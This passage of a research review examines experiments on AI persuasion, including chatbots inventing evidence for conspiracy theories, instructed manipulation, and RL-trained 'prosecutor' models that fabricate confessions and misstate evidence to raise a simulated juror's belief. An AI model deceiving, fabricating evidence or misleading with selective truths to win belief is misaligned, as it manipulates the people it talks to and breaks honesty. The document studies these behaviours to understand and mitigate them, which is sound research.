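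To estimate how persuasive a model could be with everything in its favour, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations that should have been most persuasive, given the language model, instructions, training and personalisation. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had started out opposed. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. (The July 2025 preprint gave 22.1 claims and 29.7%.)

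The average conversation had about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one. The most persuasive had about 16 accurate and seven inaccurate, or roughly three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones. If the false claims are just a by-product, banning them should reduce persuasion only slightly. Experiments that restrict persuaders to true claims can test this prediction.

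### AI at human speed

A language model can produce facts much faster than a person can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much of AI's persuasive advantage depends on that speed. All their models had the information instructions, and no reward model chose the replies. The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average and earned bonuses for doing well.

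The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than that. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they moved people by 9.7 points, though the increase could be due to chance, and the AI still moved people by 4.1 points more than they did.

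The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore limited some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

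With the limit, participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell by about half as much. This pattern fits an explanation based on information. But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so we can't tell from the experiment alone which of these mattered. In a statistical comparison, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

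The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise that implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Claims from coached debaters therefore seem to have been more persuasive, perhaps because the debaters chose their facts better or responded more directly to what people said.

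Confident tone doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer words such as "certainly" and fewer hedges than the human persuaders did, and accounting for both did not reduce its advantage.

### Reasons, or the number of reasons

If information-dense replies persuade people by teaching them relevant facts, selecting replies for belief change would favour evidence, much as the optimistic view in *Persuasion in Parallel* implies. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford is hopeful about the finding that facts persuade, but he also describes a pessimistic view, in which each side looks for facts that suit it and makes them up when it can't find any.

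It is also possible that people respond to the number of reasons they get and check hardly any of them. An AI that was not slowed down made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. Few people could weigh each claim while reading and writing replies. If so, the number of facts would itself persuade people, and a language model can easily produce many.

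The 2026 experiments give some support to this second reading. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also couldn't tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up.

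But a reader can fail to spot a false claim and still respond sensibly to what it says. Suppose the charity's chatbot invents a study in which its eye treatment cured 95% of patients, and a reader with no way to check it gives more. That reader has been misled about a fact, but giving more is a sensible response if chatbots are usually right about such things. Readers count against the hopeful reading only if they would have been persuaded just as much by a study about something irrelevant.

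Hackenburg and colleagues also list a possibility between the two. Different arguments may convince different people, so a model that makes 37 claims is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular reader, while the other 36 might do nothing. That reader would be responding to a reason, even though the number of claims predicts the change in belief. This might also explain why explicit personalisation adds so little.

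How long the effects lasted provides some indirect evidence of how the AI persuaded people. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if the AI had simply overwhelmed participants with a stream of claims, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. When the researchers asked participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. At least as large a share of the AI's effect remained, which is slight evidence that it did not simply overwhelm people, but the remaining effects are too small to compare precisely.

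The researchers assigned the position the model had to defend, which is another reason for caution. A model that can list 37 claims for a policy can probably list a similar number against it. If so, the length of the list depends mainly on the model's memory and instructions, and is weak evidence of whether the policy is good. A careful reader who knew this would still consider each fact but would give no weight to the number of facts.

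An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the number of claims and their evidential value in messages of the same length. One group would read a single strong fact about a policy, and a second would read the same fact with nine true but irrelevant ones. The second group should change their beliefs more if people respond to the number of claims, and by the same amount as the first if they respond to reasons.

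A harder version would vary whether the facts are independent. Suppose a reader thinks a policy is 50% likely to work, and each new piece of evidence is 1.2 times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. Ten independent studies should raise the reader's estimate to 86%. Ten figures that all restate the result of one study should raise it only to 55%, because nine of them add nothing new. A reader who just counts claims would reach the same estimate in both cases. The researchers would have to state clearly where each figure came from, since otherwise a reader could reasonably treat the figures as independent.

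With the same design, researchers could train a reward model on measured belief change, use it to select among replies that mix relevant facts with padding, and test whether selection increases both. If padding increased faster than relevant facts as the number of candidates rose, that would support the strong version of the bias-exploitation thesis.

### Training in successive stages

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself rather than selecting among its replies. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in three steps and tested its texts after each one. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to make texts more persuasive. They then had it imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used *preference optimization*, which trains a model directly on pairs of texts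 to favour the better one. In each pair, the better argument was the one that had raised a reader's agreement more.

In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions from the model at one of these stages, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. The table shows the average change in attitude on the study's own scale:

| Source of the texts | Average change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
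| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
| Imitation of persuasive arguments added | 0.178 |
| Preference optimization added | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitation increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimization added 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitation did little for their models and selection by a reward model helped. The results may differ because the models started with different abilities. A model trained on conspiracy websites probably argues badly, so examples of competent arguments would help it more than they would help a model that already writes well.

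The result for preference optimization doesn't show that training on belief change fails. Dalmiere and colleagues drew the pairs from the same arguments the model had already imitated, so there may have been little left to learn. The scores were also noisy. If one argument in a pair happened to go to a stubborn reader and the other to a persuadable one, training would favor the second even if it was no better. Averaging each argument's effect over many readers would reduce this problem.

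GPT-4's texts changed readers' beliefs no more than neutral ones did. This is harder to explain, because GPT-4 was instructed to persuade and had personal details about each reader, and other studies have found similar models persuasive. Both this result and the fact that the effect of training depended on people's initial attitudes raise some doubt about how well the experiment measured persuasion. The comparison also gives little evidence about which persuasive techniques were used, because it measured how far people's beliefs moved and not what had changed in the texts.

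### How strong the selection was

Choosing among 12 or 20 candidates is weak selection for a single reply; Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000. Selection becomes stronger over a whole conversation because it is repeated. By the standard distance measure, choosing each of seven replies from 12 candidates can move a conversation about as far from the model's usual behaviour as picking the best of about 160,000 complete conversations. The gains were still small, which suggests that the reward model predicted belief change imperfectly or that the candidates were very similar.

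The design also limited which replies could be selected. All the candidates for a reply followed the same instructions, so if a story was going badly, the reward model couldn't pick a reply that used facts instead. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across strategies would work better. Unlike a model trained by reinforcement learning, the persuading model also didn't learn from its successes.

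These experiments can't settle the strong version of the thesis. One used 12 candidates and another used 20, and they also used different sets of models, so either change could have caused a difference between their results.

### Influence outside paid studies

Participants in all these experiments were paid, and most had little else to do during the session but talk. There is no sign yet that AI conversations shift opinion this much in everyday life. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful, but much smaller than the price of generating text would suggest.

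The 2026 experiments include one test with real money, in which participants talked with either an AI model or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves, raised 14.7 pence more per person than the fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The stakes were low, and the donors were participants in a paid study.

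Attitudes may also be a poor guide to action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that conversations containing more information were less effective at getting people to take political action. A campaign that selected replies by the signatures or donations they produced might therefore end up with a different style from one that selected by opinion change.

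Attention could change the result even more. Suppose the charity's chatbot moves people by 10 points, but only 1 visitor in 50 stays for the whole conversation. Its average effect is 0.2 points per visitor. A short appeal that moves people by 1 point and keeps half of visitors to the end averages 0.5 points. A charity that scored its messages on all visitors would choose the short appeal. Further selection would favor whatever kept people reading, including the curiosity gaps and emotional language that win headline tests.

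## Experiments that require or forbid particular tactics

If false claims are only a by-product of supplying many facts, forbidding them should make a persuader only slightly less effective. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of restriction in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which reports four experiments on 3,996 Americans. Their results suggest that its effect depends on which side the model argues. Compared with an unrestricted model, one required to use only accurate information was about as persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories, but less than half as persuasive when arguing for them.

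### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept people who answered between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned each of them to talk with a model that argued for or against the theory. Three of the experiments allowed the model to invent evidence. The first of these used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The second used ordinary GPT-4o, as did the experiment that required accuracy.

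| Model and rule | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Average accuracy of claims, for and against (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, invention allowed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points | 70 and 79 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, invention allowed | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 77 and 89 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, accurate information only | Under +5 points | −11.2 points | 90 and 91 |

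When GPT-4o was allowed to make things up, it raised belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it. The safeguards made no detectable difference. The first experiment showed one sign of an advantage for truth, as 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for one. The fourth experiment paired each of 1,272 people with one of four newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4), which were also allowed to make things up. Across the experiments that allowed lying, truth had no consistent advantage.

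This counts against the view that persuasion favours whoever has the better evidence, but it doesn't show that people ignore evidence. In one conversation about "chemtrails", the supposed spraying of chemicals from aircraft to control people, the model described classified documents and independent laboratories that had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. The participant's belief rose from 49% to 99%. Such laboratory findings would be relevant if they existed. The participant didn't check them, but may otherwise have responded much as a careful reader would to real ones.

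Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5 in the first experiment) and as containing more new information. Selecting messages by rated quality would therefore have favoured the misleading side, even though both sides changed beliefs equally. One likely reason for the higher ratings is that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the model's arguments against a theory contradicted their views.

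The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the model might have lied, and a second model corrected the first model's false claims. Belief then fell below its starting level.

### What accurate information can still do

The rule in the third experiment, only a sentence or two in the model's instructions, required accurate and truthful arguments. It worked partly because the model did not really support the conspiracy theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then brought in accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Where the model did try to support the theory, its effect was still 67% smaller than in the second experiment.

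That comparison involves two separate groups of participants, whose average ages were about 59 and 48. The researchers also label the third experiment exploratory because they did not register its analysis in advance. Still, the result is unlikely to come from more stubborn participants, because arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before.

The remaining rise of just under 5 points was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, and describe three ways to do it: emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, and placing true claims side by side so that they imply something false. American University's *Insights and Impact* gives the example of a Chicago Tribune headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccine. Readers infer that the vaccine caused the death, although the headline says only that one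 followed the other.

Leaving out facts can greatly change what a reader believes. Suppose there are ten independent facts about whether the charity's eye programme works, three in favour and seven against, and each changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the programme works should end up at about 16% after hearing all ten. If the charity accurately reports only the three favourable facts, a reader who takes them as a fair sample ends up at 77%.

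But paltering may not account for all of the remaining effect. The model's claims averaged 90 out of 100 for accuracy, so they probably still included some errors. Some of the theories may also have been partly true. The topics included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and accurate evidence could reasonably make an unsure person more confident of that. The quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 8 to 13 points in the first three experiments, but this result has the same problem, because a partly true theory is easier to support accurately.

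When models are free to lie, they seem to rarely rely on paltering (misleading people with true statements) alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to steer people towards wrong answers. The AI persuaders made false statements in 51% of their conversations and misleading but true ones in 37%. Only 51 of all 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. The judges may have missed some cases, because they agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

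So the third experiment shows how well a model misleads with true statements when it is first told not to lie, without practice or feedback. If a developer trained a model to change beliefs and rejected every false claim, the choice of which truths to tell would be one of the main things training could still improve. The experiment still gives some support to truth filters, because inventing evidence helped the false side a lot, and simply telling the model not to lie removed most of that benefit while making the other side almost no less persuasive.

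### Taking away the facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried the opposite restriction. Their participants already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average confidence of about 82 out of 100, and a GPT-4 model tried to talk them out of it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, with 1,290 people, only one of these changes clearly reduced the effect:

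| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 points |
| Model told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 points |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants told the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Model told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

When it could not use evidence, the model relied on stories, analogies and sympathy. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked the participant to think of the people affected, such as the first responders on 9/11. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

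Even the 3.8-point drop may overstate the effect of stories and sympathy. The model still told participants that the theory was false, and some of them may have just believed it. In a second experiment, belief also fell by 1.4 points when people talked with a model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. If the same thing happened in the first experiment, the stories, the sympathy and the model's claim that the theory was false would together account for only about 2.4 points.

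The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Citing an expert body, for example, may persuade people who would never check the source. Across four versions of the conversation, opening messages with more evidence and rebuttal were associated with larger falls in belief, as were those that cited more sources and experts. Storytelling, rapport and appeals to empathy were not.

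The brief version helps show whether people respond to reasons or just to the number of them. It had about half as many words and a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation, down from 26.2), yet it persuaded people at least about as well. The estimate allows for a loss of at most 1.5 points. If persuasion depended mostly on quantity, cutting that much should have weakened the effect more, although 17.7 claims is still a lot for a reader to take in.

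Facts may matter less for other kinds of belief. Popular conspiracy theories are unusual because there is so much specific evidence against them, most of which the model can supply. But Costello and colleagues cite work by Lin and others on national elections in Canada and Poland, where AI canvassers were far less persuasive without factual claims.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports conversations about events still in the news. After the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when little was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on advice to use credible sources and admit uncertainty. That advice is a reasonable argument when nobody knows the answer, so a persuader who lacks facts doesn't have to turn to emotional pressure. The same advice is less useful to a persuader who needs people to feel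 certain.

### Telling a model to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues required manipulation in some conversations. Their nine studies covered three topics in each of the UK, the US and India. In every study, a third of the participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to use manipulative cues such as guilt and false urgency. Another third talked with the same model given only a hidden goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive. The rest read a set of one-sided cards.

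The researchers recorded whether people who already leaned towards the model's position became much surer of it, and whether people who leaned against it switched. They also gave participants the chance to sign a petition or consult an adviser, and to give up or stake part of their bonus. The table gives odds ratios comparing each group with the people who read cards. In the finance studies, for instance, 65% of people who leaned against the model's position switched after talking with the manipulative model, compared with 35% after reading cards, which gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks a 95% interval that excludes 1.

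| Outcome | Policy: told to manipulate / goal only | Finance: told to manipulate / goal only | Health: told to manipulate / goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became much surer | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Switched sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Agreed to petition or advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

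The topic affected the results more than the model's instructions did. For investments, talking with the model was far more effective than reading cards, but for health supplements it was no better when the model was given only a goal, and on one measure it was worse. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from real users. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to agree to act on policy and health, though fewer of them became much surer of their view.

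The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where the extra manipulation brought no detectable gain on any of the four outcomes. They conclude, mainly from this result, that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how well it succeeds.

Still, the table gives some reason to think that the instructions helped. The manipulative model did at least as well as the goal-only model in all twelve comparisons. It did detectably better in three, which measured increased confidence about investments and two kinds of change in belief about health. In health, 55% of opponents switched after talking with the manipulative model and 41% after talking with the goal-only model. Manipulation may not be the reason, because participants also found the goal-only health model less knowledgeable and less helpful. It may have persuaded fewer people just because its conversation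 was dull and scripted.

In the policy conversations, fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an out-group or casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant was associated with more. None of the cues was detectably associated with signing or donating. However, another language model counted the cues, and it matched human judgements only 57% of the time on difficult cases, so its errors would hide weak associations.

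### Anthropic's comparison from 2024

An early test of this kind was *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), by the AI company Anthropic. Several Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words on 28 topics, such as rules for AI companions, under four different instructions. The models were told to make a compelling case, to combine emotional, logical and ethical appeals expertly, or to use logical reasoning. Under the fourth instruction, they could make up facts, statistics and sources. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument.

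The version that allowed fabrication was the most persuasive overall. Logic and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language. Only three people read each argument, so the scores for single arguments were very noisy. Even the best model of the time, Claude 3 Opus, was much weaker than today's models.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that asking for facts and evidence worked best, which supports the second finding. The fabrication result has less support. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no gain from telling a model to fabricate, and invented statistics alone added almost nothing in a small debate study by Timm and colleagues. Anthropic's deceptive arguments may have won because they were full of specific evidence, while none of the other three instructions specifically asked for statistics or sources. True statistics could have provided that evidence just as well.

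The conspiracy experiments suggest that lying should matter more when a writer has very little true material to use, as when arguing that the moon landing was faked. A writer arguing for or against regulating AI companions has plenty of true things to say, and so gains little from making up more.

### Why a poor manipulator proves little

A model instructed to manipulate has to choose tactics without knowing which will work. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have chosen poorly, since fear and guilt were among the three cues it used most and both were associated with less belief change. The list of cues also came from experts who named tactics they recognised as manipulative, and participants may have recognised them too. Selecting replies by how much they change beliefs doesn't require such a list. If casting doubt on institutions works and inducing guilt doesn't, selection will keep the first tactic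 and drop the second.

Safety training also complicates these experiments, because a model may only partly follow an instruction to manipulate. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A low score on a test that instructs a model to manipulate can therefore reflect safety training as well as lack of skill. Refusals probably had little effect on the results of the Google DeepMind studies, which used Gemini 3 Pro, but the researchers suspect that its safeguards made it less engaging on health.

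The most important limitation of these experiments is that they compare averages, while selection picks out the best messages. Suppose that a chatbot's factual replies raise support for the charity by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and its manipulative replies raise it by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Manipulation would do worse in an experiment that compared the two instructions. But if effects are normally distributed, the best of 100 factual replies would raise support by about 7.5 points, and the best of 100 manipulative ones by about 14. A charity that measured every reply accurately and kept the best would nearly always choose a manipulative one.

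The effects of factual replies could just as easily vary more, with a few decisive facts persuading far better than anything else. Selection would then favour evidence even more strongly than the averages do. None of these studies estimated how much the effects of individual replies vary under each instruction. To find out, researchers could put factual and manipulative replies in a single pool, test each one on many people, and see which kind is the most persuasive as the pool grows. Repeating the test with every false claim removed would show how much a truth filter still protects readers once a persuader can search for the best way around it.

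## AI persuaders trained against simulated audiences

Reinforcement learning allows much stronger selection than keeping the best of 12 or 20 replies, but it requires scoring thousands of attempts. Paying people to read them all would be slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the reader and reward the persuader for changing that model's stated opinion.

### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

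*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The cases come from trial records of 1674 to 1913, which *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had divided into items of evidence. The prosecutor sees the full list of evidence and has three rounds to convince a juror that the defendant is guilty. The fixed list makes inventions easy to detect, because any witness or document that appears neither on the list nor in the case background must be made up.

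The main prosecutors were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and gave a probability of guilt after each round. The prosecutor's reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers instructed the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty. Training lasted 100 steps on 1,121 cases, with another 100 cases held out for testing.

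| With a juror who starts at 10% | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of guilt, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Rise in probability of guilt, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Invented claims per game | About 1 | More than 6 |

The smaller model brought the juror to 59% on average before training and 96% afterwards. The largest possible rise was 0.90, so almost no further gain was possible.

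In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B model first used real evidence, including a constable's testimony that he had found the clothes under a bed, and the juror went from 10% to 45%. The juror explained that the case still lacked an eyewitness to the theft or a confession. In the next round, the model responded to these doubts by inventing a note in one defendant's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also invented a surveillance video from the public house, although the last trials in the collection took place in 1913.

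### What changed as training went on

Invented claims became more common throughout training, increasing about sixfold over the full 100 steps, while the 4B model's effect on the juror rose by three quarters. The number of different misaligned (deceptive or coercive) tactics per game rose by a little over a quarter. So the models mainly came to rely more heavily on tactics they already used.

The invented claims also became cruder. Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims from each model at steps 0, 50 and 100, then asked the models from all three stages whether the claims were true. Every version of a model found the later claims easier to recognise as false. But later versions were worse at recognising the same claims, and all versions did worse when asked in the middle of the trial. Some of the invented claims may therefore have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

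Extra training made the models almost perfect at recognising fabrications, but they still used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

These results support the strong thesis's claim that bad tactics increase with selection, at least for deception. They don't show where the increase would stop with a human audience because, unlike Gao and colleagues, the researchers had no second score to compare with the one they optimized. Real jurors might have stopped believing the prosecutor at step 30, and the reward would have kept rising.

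### Why a stubborn juror made things worse

The researchers compared a neutral juror, which started at 50%, with a stubborn one, which started at 10% and was instructed to demand overwhelming evidence and discount mere rhetoric. At step 100, 73% of games with the neutral juror contained an invented claim, compared with nearly all games with the stubborn juror.

Bayes' rule suggests why. Suppose the true evidence is 24 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent. A juror who starts at 50% should end at 96%, which leaves the prosecutor little reason to make anything up. A juror who starts at 10% should end at only 73%. Getting that juror to 96% would take evidence 216 times as likely under guilt. The prosecutor has no more true evidence to offer, so, as in the earlier situation, any further gains from selection have to come from something else.

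Because this juror could not check anything, its scepticism only raised the amount of apparent evidence needed to persuade it, and did not necessarily make it safer from manipulation. A charity would be similarly tempted to offer more apparent evidence if its donors demanded more proof but never looked at the studies.

The juror's instructions also limit what the experiment shows about cognitive biases. The juror was told to follow Bayes' rule and that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but also that whatever the prosecutor revealed "is always true". A careful reader who believed this would be right to find a written confession convincing. The prosecutor was exploiting misplaced trust in the evidence, which is a different weakness from being swayed by a rhyme or a round number.

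### Which tactics went with larger effects

To find out what the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games played by the two models under various instructions. Some games allowed only one of 42 persuasive tactics, so rare tactics appeared more often. They calculated how each tactic's use related to the juror's final belief, after removing average differences between cases, models and instructions.

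The tactics most strongly associated with a larger effect included misrepresenting real evidence, inventing false information and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to conclude. For example, one model wrote that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". Logical argument and anchoring were also associated with larger effects. The reward favoured any tactic that worked, whether good or bad, but inventing a confession may be easier for a small model than building a better argument from the same eight or ten facts.

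These are correlations, and successful persuasion may partly cause belief coercion rather than result from it. A prosecutor who has already brought the juror to 85% is more likely to announce that the probability is over 90%. For invention, the correlation might understate how well it works, if the model invents things mainly when honest arguments have failed.

The way the study categorizes tactics is a bigger problem for the question of biases. The researchers counted 11 of the 42 tactics as misaligned and 31 as aligned. The aligned list includes anchoring, a standard example of a cognitive bias, as well as priming, framing, time pressure, artificial scarcity, and presenting information because it confirms what the reader already believes. The study therefore measures deception and coercion well, but a prosecutor that learned to exploit anchoring would count as aligned.

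Belief coercion is the exception that comes closest to a non-rational means of persuasion. Announcing a probability of 90% combines a confident tone with an exact number but adds no fact about the case. Its use grew during training, which is the study's best evidence that selection favored a technique of the kind psychologists have tested.

### What a penalty left

In another set of runs, the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic that the auditing model found in a game. This penalty was heavy, since three kinds of tactic would cancel the prosecutor's gain from moving the stubborn juror from 10% to 100% certainty. But because the penalty counted kinds of tactic, six invented claims in a game reduced the reward by the same amount as one.

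The penalised runs lasted 200 steps. In some of them, the models first learned from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. The last column below is a rough estimate of how much of the ordinary training gain the penalised runs kept, assuming that the reported increases apply to the starting effects of 0.49 and 0.37.

| Starting point | Model | Fall in misaligned tactics | Increase in effect on the juror | Share of the unpenalised gain |
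|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clean examples | Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% | 36% |
| No clean examples | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% | 20% |
| Clean examples | Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 41% |
| Clean examples | Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 37% |

On this estimate, between three fifths and four fifths of the gain disappeared when misaligned tactics were penalised. Those tactics were not necessarily required to achieve it, though. The 8B model kept nearly twice as much of its gain when given good examples, which suggests that it had not found some effective honest arguments in its first penalised run. But the penalised models still used some misaligned tactics, so part of the remaining gain may not have come from honest persuasion. The penalty also reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts.

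Instructions alone did much less. Before training, a prompt that listed the forbidden tactics reduced their use by 6% in the 4B model and 14% in the 8B model, and clean examples reduced it further. But when the researchers trained the models on belief alone, much of the bad behaviour returned. In one game, the 4B model wrote that it would make no false claims. It then presented an invented letter in which the victim's secretary threatened the defendant, but described it as a threat by the defendant.

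In the theft case, a penalised prosecutor still brought the same juror from 10% to 82% in two rounds, without the note or the video. It described its approach as logical appeal and framing. In those rounds, it left out testimony by one defendant's wife that she had carried the bag into the front room herself. That testimony might have made the bag's movements look less suspicious, but omitting it is not one of the 11 penalised tactics. A penalty like this is therefore a stronger version of the logical check, but it also misses selective use of evidence.

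### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models (Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages at a time. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

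One training method taught the model to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Keeping the better of two messages is weak selection, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of only 0.19 nats, compared with 1.57 for keeping the best of 12. The models also went through the training examples only once.

Training raised the models' win rates against their original versions by 0.1 to 7.5 percentage points. A second model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of undesirable content. The table gives the share of messages containing each kind, with the relative change in brackets.

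| Content | Model | Before | Imitating winners | Also learning from comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Misleading sales claims | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+13%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| Populist language in speeches | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+9%) |
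| "Disinformation" in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| "Disinformation" in speeches | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| "Disinformation" in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| "Disinformation" in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

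The best-known result, a 189% rise in disinformation, is an increase from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. The only criterion for disinformation was whether a post contained a number missing from the source. This would catch a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, as one did, but it would also flag a true figure that the model had learned elsewhere.

Some of the paper's headline comparisons also combine results from separate runs. Its summary pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain comes from a run in which Llama learned from comments, and the disinformation figure comes from one in which Qwen imitated winning messages.

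The undesirable content probably did not cause most of the gains. When Llama learned from customers' comments, its win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, while misleading claims rose by 0.3 points. Even if each extra misleading pitch turned a 50% chance of winning into a certain win, together they would add less than 0.2 points to the win rate. Qwen made more misleading claims but hardly won any more sales, and Llama's posts became more popular while its disinformation fell. Something else about the messages must have appealed to the audience, but the five tests did not identify it.

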